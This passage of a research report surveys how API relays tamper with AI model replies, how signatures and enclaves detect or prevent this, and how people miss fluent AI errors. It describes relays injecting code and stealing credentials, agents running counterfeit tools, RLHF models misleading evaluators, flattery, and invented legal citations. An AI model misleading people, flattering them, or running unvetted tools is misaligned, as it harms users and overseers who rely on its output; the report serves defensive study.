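2. The relay decrypts the request, reads which model the user wants and attaches a credential that the provider will accept.
3. The relay encrypts the request again and sends it to the provider.
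4. The provider encrypts its reply, which gives the total as 4,180 euros, and sends it to the relay. The relay decrypts it, encrypts it again and passes it on.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing messages on either side of the relay. But the relay is the intended endpoint of both connections, so it holds the request and the reply as readable text. If it changes 4,180 to 4,810 in the reply, the software still receives a correctly encrypted message from the service it meant to contact. The relay also controls the model name and token count that come with the reply, so neither is good evidence of what happened. Some relays forward requests to other relays, and the user chooses only the first.

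Encrypting the whole message from the user to the provider would prevent changes, but it would also hide the model's name, which the relay needs to forward the request.

### Two field measurements of relays

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 through online shops, including the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine relays, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into replies. Two relays interfered only under certain conditions. The researchers also planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service as bait, and 17 relays used them. One relay took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had planted.

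Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. An automatic screen flagged 91 of 3,332 replies to requests for code and setup instructions as possibly harmful. The researchers read all 91 and judged them harmless. They therefore confirmed no cases of injected code, but nobody knows how many harmful replies the screen would miss.

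| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | 28 paid, 400 free | 20 paid |
| How the researchers found them | Online marketplaces, shops and public communities | Chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches |
| Requests | Agent work with tools and credentials | Single harmless requests, with no credentials and no tools run |
| Injected code | 9 relays | None confirmed |

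These results are compatible. Whether a reply contains injected code depends mostly on who runs the relay, so the number of relays matters more than the number of replies. The 3,332 replies would make an injection rate above 0.09% unlikely only if they were independent. If 2.1% of all relays inject code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a random set of 20 has about a 65% chance of including none of them. Even if the true share were 14%, that chance would still be 5%.

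The samples also come from different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues required public prices, an English interface, payment by card or PayPal and a minimum deposit of at most $15, which probably excluded most of the relays that Liu and colleagues tested. Their requests also gave a dishonest operator little reason to act, so a relay that waits for a valuable credential or a long agent session would have looked honest. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against pooling the two rates, and a company can't use either one as the risk of a particular relay.

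Wu and colleagues did find other problems. In the first round of tests, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls for requests that had switched tools off, 24 of them from a single relay. In the second round, 11 to 18 days later, no relay did this. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 and two relays reported 4,416. The relays may have added instructions to the requests or altered the token counts. A customer who also has an official account can easily compare the counts, but the comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

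### Comparing answers with the official service

A relay can also substitute a different model and pass on its replies unchanged. To test for this, Wu and colleagues chose, for each model, 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked the relay and the official service each question five times and compared the shares of correct answers. They used a statistical test to identify differences unlikely to be due to chance.

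In the first round, the test flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a difference between the groups at least this large would arise about 7% of the time, and the sample was not random, so the link with price is only suggestive. The gaps between flagged relays and the official service varied widely. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service, while the test flagged another relay for a gap of less than six percentage points.

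A flag shows that the answers differ but not why. One relay lost its flag when the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers. Another had given the model a coding program's instructions, which could have lowered its score even if the model was the same. The clearest sign of a swap came from a relay that matched the official service in the first round but scored 25 points below it in the second. Some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were right. The relay may have been sending some of its traffic to an older model.

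Results also changed between rounds. Three of the nine flagged relays were not flagged again, and two others were flagged for the first time, so one test before signing a contract is not enough.

Wu and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by mixing answers from cheaper models into official ones. This is how often the test flagged the mixture in 1,000 simulations:

| Cheaper model mixed in | 10% of answers replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
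|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 for Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 for GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna for GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

The test never flagged a mixture made only of official answers. A relay that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the related but cheaper GPT-6 Luna would nearly always pass. Real detection rates are probably lower than the measured ones, because the researchers chose the questions using the same cheaper-model answers they used to measure detection.

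*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two other tests, neither of which needs an answer key. Model Equality Testing collects many replies from the service and from a trusted source, compares them character by character or token by token, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. It needs only text, so it works on closed models. For the Rank-based Uniformity Test, the tester runs a copy of the model on their own computer, generates about 100 replies to each prompt, and finds where the service's reply ranks among them by probability. If the service runs the same model, its replies should be spread evenly across the ranks. This test has trouble detecting small changes; its developers could not reliably use it to tell a model from a version compressed to 8 bits per weight, which a service might use to save memory.

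### Comparing tokens with a trusted run

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, can detect much smaller changes because it checks each token. The software that samples tokens generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and settings should choose the same tokens.

In practice the two runs don't match exactly, because rounding varies slightly with the type of chip and with how many requests it is handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model received the same prompt 1,000 times and always took the most probable token, yet produced 80 different replies. A useful test therefore has to measure the size of each disagreement.

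Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's raw score and choosing the token with the highest total:

total = raw score + T × random number

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Token-DiFR subtracts the total of the token the service returned from the highest total in the trusted run. Suppose the trusted copy gives "180" a raw score of 5.0 and "810" a raw score of 2.0, the seed produces random numbers of 0.4 and 1.1, and T is 1. The totals are then 5.4 and 3.1. If the service returned "180", the difference is 0. If it returned "810", the difference is 2.3, which is far too large for rounding to explain, because rounding normally changes the choice only when two totals are almost tied.

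The tester caps very large differences, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs. More than 98% of tokens match when the service is running correctly. A small fault often leaves over 95% of them unchanged, which is why the test needs a lot of text:

| Deviation from the promised setup | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | Within 300 |
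| Wrong seed | About 100 to 500 |
| Cached results stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | About 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand |

These figures are for two models with about 8 billion parameters. On a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard average failed to detect the temperature change when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. It also missed a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Using the same hardware for both runs solved the problem, as did giving more weight to rare large differences.

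Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers can use it only on open models. A company that buys GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 through a relay can only compare answers. The developer of a closed model can still use the test to check its own servers for accidental serving faults. The tester also needs the seed and the exact sampling method. Setting the temperature to zero removes randomness, so no seed is needed, but a dishonest service could run the proper model only for requests with that setting.

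Providers could supply stronger evidence by sending a compressed record of the model's activations along with the reply. With this method, called Activation-DiFR, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. The record confirms the calculation but not that the model chose the words, because a service could compute a valid record for text from any source. A full mathematical proof that the service ran the right model is still impractical. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

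### What a provider signature covers

All of these tests use many replies to assess a service. A company about to pay a bill needs to know whether the total in one particular reply was altered, but a single altered total would hardly change Token-DiFR's average.

Reading the reply for signs of tampering doesn't work well. Luo and colleagues set up a relay that altered coding replies and tested several content detectors on them, allowing 5% false alarms. The best detector, a perplexity filter, caught 30% of 353 altered solutions to programming exercises. It caught 9% of 58 altered fixes to Django, a web framework, which is not much more than its false alarm rate. Ordinary software tests didn't help either, because they checked what the code did, not whether it was secure.

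A screen for unusual replies flagged 89% of plain injections but only about half of those designed to evade detection, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a summary of Liu and colleagues' study. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that lists of permitted commands and review by a second model helped only partly. They call for guarantees from the provider.

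Luo and colleagues' own defense is a digital signature. It rejected every altered reply in the same tests and accepted every unaltered original. It relies on a pair of keys. The provider signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For a payment agent, it works like this:

1. The provider publishes its public key and a statement that it signs replies. A small program on the user's computer, which Luo and colleagues call a shim, gets both directly from the provider or as part of its own signed installation file. They must not come through the relay, which could replace them.
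2. The model replies with a tool call, such as an instruction to pay Norden Print 4,180 euros. A gateway on the provider's side reduces the reply to the parts that determine what the agent will do, namely the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, in order, and the reason the model stopped.
3. The gateway computes a hash of those parts, a short code that changes if any of them changes. It combines this with a hash of the user's request, the session number and the turn number, and signs the result.
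4. The relay forwards the reply and the signature. It can still read the tool call.
5. The shim computes the same hashes from the request it sent and the reply it received, and checks them against the signature. It passes the tool call to the agent only if everything matches.

If the relay changes 4,180 to 4,810, the hashes differ and the shim rejects the reply. The request hash prevents the relay from substituting a genuine reply to another question, and the turn number prevents it from reusing an old one. The shim also rejects replies with no signature, because this provider always signs. The relay can still withhold the reply, but then the user sees that something is wrong.

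The gateway leaves details such as spacing and field order out of the signature because honest relays often change them. If it signed the exact characters, many replies from honest relays would fail the check. Luo and colleagues' version raised no false alarms on 694 clean agent replies, so its false alarm rate on similar traffic is probably below about 0.4%. They didn't test replies that a relay had reassembled from a stream or converted from one provider's format to another's.

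The signature also doesn't cover plain text. If the model returns the invoice record as text instead of as a tool call, the relay can change the total without invalidating the signature. A company can get this protection by having the model submit extracted values through a tool call. Otherwise, the provider would have to sign the text as well.

The provider only has to create one key pair, publish a policy and sign each reply. Luo and colleagues measured about 3 milliseconds of added time per call, compared with nearly 18 seconds for the model's answer. They ran the tests on their own gateway, not a live provider's. The main obstacle is adoption. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider offering signed replies.

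### Sealing the relay in protected hardware

A relay operator can offer protection without waiting for the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a relay that handles readable text only inside an enclave. An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens there.

The user still needs to know which program is running inside the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Software on the user's computer compares this hash with that of a published version that the user, or someone the user trusts, has inspected, and sends the request only if the two match. The enclave then passes the request and the reply along unchanged, while accounts and billing are handled outside it.

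| | Provider signature | Sealed relay |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it, besides the user | The provider | The relay operator |
| What it protects from changes | Tool calls and the reason for stopping | The whole request and reply |
| Whether the operator can read the messages | Yes, unless the user adds encryption | No, but message sizes and timing remain visible |
| What the user must trust | The provider and its key | The provider, the hardware and the inspected program |
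| Typical added time | About 3 milliseconds | About 6 milliseconds for short messages |

Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack, including changing tool calls and stealing credentials. All four succeeded against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS. Their threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical effects or the processor's behavior. Researchers have broken other enclaves with such attacks.

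The result also depends on the quality of the inspection. The trusted part of AEGIS has only 851 lines, and Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in it to see whether coding agents would find them. Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. Ten flaws are a small test, and a flaw that a hostile author tried to hide could be harder to find.

For most companies, connecting directly to the provider is simpler than either method. This prevents a relay from changing the reply, but the company loses the relay's lower prices and choice of models.

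### Correct output from a counterfeit tool

Agents also run tools that other people wrote, which raises another provenance problem. In 2026, for example, OpenAI released a program that removes personal information from documents. Someone else posted a copy with the same description, but the copy also loaded software for stealing data.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this kind of copy in *SINGED*. An agent receives an ordinary task, such as removing personal details from a document, and finds three tools with similar names. All three return exactly the same correct file, but one, the counterfeit, also does something forbidden, such as sending data elsewhere.

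In the first experiment, agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of 180 trials, and the output was correct in all 180. In a larger experiment with 20 models, agents ran it in 167 of 1,500 trials and still completed the task in all 167. A company that checked only the finished files would have found nothing wrong.

The total variation distance between the outputs is zero here, so no check that sees only the request and the output can do better than guessing. A provider's signature wouldn't help, because the model did generate the call to the counterfeit tool. Detection requires evidence from the run itself, such as a hash of the program the agent executed and a log of the files and network addresses it used.

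When models ran the counterfeit, it was almost always first in the list of tools (162 of 167 runs). In the original experiment, when the counterfeit came first, an instruction to compare all three tools cut counterfeit runs from 27 of 60 to none. The instruction worked less well when the harmful code was in a secondary file. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never ran the counterfeit when they had a choice of three tools, but ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only one available. A company can reduce this risk by giving its agents a fixed set of inspected tools instead of letting them search for one.

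### A genuine reply can still be wrong

If the relay changes nothing but the model misreads the printer's bill, the shim will still accept the signed instruction and the agent will pay 4,810 euros. Provenance checks can establish which model wrote a reply and whether it was changed, but not whether it is true.

The valid signature would still help whoever investigates the payment, because it rules out the relay as the source of the error and leaves only the model, the provider's own systems and the bill.

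## How well people catch plausible errors

When software can't establish whether a reply is true, a person often has to decide. That person has only the text and any sources within reach, without the model's probabilities or activations. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge statements they can't check. They have found that statements seem truer when they are familiar or easy to read.

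In a classic 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino, college students rated how true 60 plausible statements were on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time and the rest were new. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones hardly changed. A 2010 review of 51 studies by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

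Later experiments confirmed the effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr analyzed truth ratings from 567 people, which averaged 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The gap shrank as the delay between readings grew from minutes to a month, but it didn't disappear. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted facts the participants knew.

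Ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, can have a similar effect. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, but not the others. Text from a language model is nearly always easy to read, and a wrong invoice total may seem more believable when the cover note repeats it. But these experiments used trivia that participants couldn't look up, so they are a poor guide to how well a clerk who has the bill would spot the wrong total.

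### Two medical studies with similar scores

Two studies of future doctors judging AI answers report accuracies of 55% and 56%, but the two groups made very different mistakes.

The 55% comes from *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025). At four centers in China, 137 trainees in general practice judged answers and explanations that ChatGPT-4o had produced for a medical exam. They worked in supervised groups so that they couldn't look anything up. Half of what they saw contained an error, usually a wrong answer but sometimes a faulty explanation of a right one. The median trainee accepted 86% of the correct items and 74% of the faulty ones. That is a detection rate of only 26%, with a false alarm rate of 14%. (The paper uses "false alarm" for a faulty item that a trainee accepted, so it gives the false alarm rate as 74%.)

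The paper also reports 44.2% accuracy on complex clinical cases. This is ChatGPT-4o's own score after experts had checked its work, not the trainees' score. The trainees were significantly less accurate on these cases than on the rest of the exam.

The 56% comes from Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*. During a revision lecture, 148 final-year students at Imperial College London judged ten answers by GPT-3.5, five of them wrong. On the median question, 61% of the students judged the answer correctly, or 56% after the researchers excluded those who gave a vague or mistaken reason. Averaging the results separately for wrong and right answers gives a clearer picture:

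| Who judged the answers | Faulty answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General practice trainees | 26% | 14% |
| Final-year medical students | 71% | 43% |

The trainees accepted most answers, while the students rejected many, including many good ones. At these rates, if each group reviewed 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, the trainees would catch 13 errors and flag 133 good answers. The students would catch about 36 errors and flag about 410 good answers. A company that measured only overall accuracy might think the two groups were equally suitable as reviewers.

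The students' figures are less certain, because the share who responded fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last, and those who were unsure may have dropped out. Both studies also used models that newer ones outperform. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people who rarely see errors probably check less carefully.

Expert knowledge helps, but how much depends on the questions. In *MedHalu* (2024), a test of detecting false answers to health questions, medical experts had a macro-F1 of 0.79 on one set of questions but scored poorly on another. Experts also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed 21 publications, only five of which tested anything. In one of the five, the expert raters agreed only moderately.

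### Errors met in the course of a task

People in these tests knew they were supposed to judge the answers. In ordinary work, people are trying to finish some other task and may never ask whether a reply is true.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes a randomized experiment in which people used either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model to choose between cars. Those using the language model took about half the time and were equally accurate on routine questions. On a question that the model handled badly, almost half of them made the wrong choice. They still rated the results as at least as reliable as the other group did.

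Dang and Nguyen report in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* that only 20% of 211 second-year students at a UK business school identified a false AI answer in an assessment, even though they were being graded.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how people behave when they accept or correct such errors. They gave 77 people, recruited at two universities, a GPT-4 chatbot with instructions to supply plausible falsehoods and defend them. The participants had 15 minutes for each task:

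- Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and argued, for instance, that matches matter on the moon because oxygen is limited.
- Summarize a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, such as sneezing to flush out "cells" instead of "particulates".
- Plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false details to offer, including wrong admission prices and places in other cities.

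A browser extension logged every click, scroll, copy and paste. Software then sorted short stretches of activity into groups and compared them with how far each person's final work reflected the planted errors:

| Task | People less affected by the errors | People more affected by the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items on their own | Switched between the chatbot and the answer sheet three or four times in ten seconds |
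| Summary | Went to particular places in the text and edited them | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages near the end |
| Trip | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |

Careful users also tended to read the task itself before turning to the chatbot. This happened in the summary and trip tasks, but never among the people most affected by the errors. One careful participant asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon and used the information to make a ranking, while others asked for a finished ranking. Some people had doubts and, after hesitating, questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its answer, perhaps because it always gave a plausible justification.

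These habits may not be why people made fewer errors, since those who knew more about the subject or cared more about the task might also have pasted less. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and interpreted only 18 of the 154 groups of behavior that the software found. It would be worth testing whether telling people to read the task first reduces errors.

Surveys suggest that many people notice errors mainly when an answer looks wrong. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 68% of the 187 AI users surveyed said they had encountered a hallucination. More than half of those had recognized it mainly by the poor quality of the content, a sign that is missing when the error is fluent. Nearly half of the users said hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss.

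In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify false answers. Only 46% of the usable comments described any verification, and nearly a third of those described going back to the same model, for instance by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. Most of the others described impressions, such as that an answer seemed illogical, too long or too general.

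People may rely more on an answer's appearance as the work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on form and fluency and accepted wrong answers that were well written. But the researchers changed both the scoring forms and the tasks between rounds, so the harder material may not be the only cause.

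### Brain responses to missed errors

People do much better when they have just seen what the text describes. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 volunteers a picture for six seconds, then a model's one-sentence description of it, one word at a time. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error, such as a wrong number of objects. The volunteers judged 84% of the sentences correctly. The published figures imply that they flagged about 88% of the false sentences and about 20% of the true ones.

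The researchers also recorded brain activity with EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp. When volunteers recognized an error, the false word produced a stronger response than a true word, beginning about a tenth of a second after it appeared. When they missed the error, the response did not differ significantly from that to a true word. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a fluent error can fail to trigger the brain's usual process for checking facts.

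The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each volunteer missed only about seven errors, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.46 standard deviations or more. Brain responses at around 0.4 seconds, when the brain typically reacts to a word that doesn't fit, also did not differ significantly between recognized and missed errors. The researchers therefore think people may register a conflict without becoming aware of it.

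The researchers also trained classifiers to identify false words from the EEG alone. On people the classifiers had not seen before, the best one distinguished recognized errors from true words with an AUROC of 0.86. For missed errors against true words, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52. The classifiers also failed to distinguish recognized errors from missed ones, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.54. If missed errors produced the same response as true words, this should have been about as easy as distinguishing recognized errors from true words, so the classifiers probably had too few missed errors to learn from.

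### How sure readers become

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with how likely people thought the answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

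Explanations can also discourage checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people who received explanations thought the answers were better, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on both wrong and correct answers. Explanations therefore seem to raise trust in general.

Readers can miss doubt even when a model expresses it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of a statement from 1 to 5 before and after reading a model's response to it. The responses contradicted the statement outright, contradicted it indirectly, agreed first and objected later, or only agreed. Most forms of objection did not reliably make the inaccuracy clear to readers. If a user gives an invoice total as 4,810 euros, replying "The bill shows 4,180" is therefore safer than praising the user's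 careful work and then suggesting a review of the figures.

Training can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Many developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people with limited time judge answers from models before and after RLHF. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems after RLHF, although the models had not become better at the tasks.

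Users' preferences may add to the problem. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), participants knew which statements were false, yet 61% preferred a response that left the falsehoods unmarked to one that marked them, and 69% preferred a confident falsehood to an admission that the model didn't know. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and later said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The problem there was flattery more than factual errors, but it showed that approval can be a poor training target in a widely used product too.

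### Invented citations in court

Court filings are some of the clearest field evidence that professionals pass on plausible errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer submitted a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the lawyer asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions, couldn't find them and told the court.

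Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has grown since. The total isn't a detection rate, because nobody knows how many false citations have gone unnoticed. The database also probably overrepresents the errors that are easiest to prove. An opposing lawyer or judge can find out with a single search that a cited case doesn't exist, but has to read a real decision to find out that a brief misdescribes it.

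Courts have generally held the people and organizations using AI responsible for its errors. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have penalized lawyers for failing in their professional duty to check AI output in their filings. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

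### Warnings, marks, sources and answering first

A general warning is the simplest remedy, but it works poorly. In one of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no significant effect on whether medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, advice about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail did better, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A clerk would probably benefit more from being told that the model misreads blurred totals than from being told that it can be wrong.

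A more specific warning marks the passages where the model is uncertain. In a second experiment on car searches, the search tool colored figures according to the model's confidence, and users spotted more of the wrong ones. But confident errors stay unmarked, and the marks elsewhere may make them look more reliable. Matching the wording to the model's confidence has the same weakness, although Steyvers and colleagues found that it narrowed the gap between readers' confidence and the model's accuracy.

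Source links help when people use them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or had inconsistent explanations. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the benefit of sources to making answers easier to check. But Ryser and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented, and lost that trust only after looking them up. A link to the exact line of a bill is therefore more useful than a list of documents at the end of a reply.

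A reviewer can also answer the question before seeing the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs on nutrition decisions in *To Trust or to Think*. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. Answering first also takes time, since the reviewer does much of the work that the model was supposed to save. Reading the total off an invoice before opening the model's record could be quick, but working through a long legal analysis could take hours.

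Making people more suspicious of a model's answers may also make them reject good ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested disclaimers, highlighting and answers that left the conclusion for the reader to work out. Their 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures. The remedies reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. A company that tries such a remedy should measure how often its reviewers reject correct answers, how often they catch wrong ones, and how long each review takes.

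Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, recommend checking one claim at a time, because confirming one statement can make a reviewer trust the statements next to it too much. Their reviewer identifies what evidence each claim needs, requires more where a mistake could do more harm, and records which source settled it. They don't report a test of whether this improves detection. Checking this way would take longer than reading a reply once, but a company could limit the extra work to claims that affect a payment, a diagnosis or a court filing.
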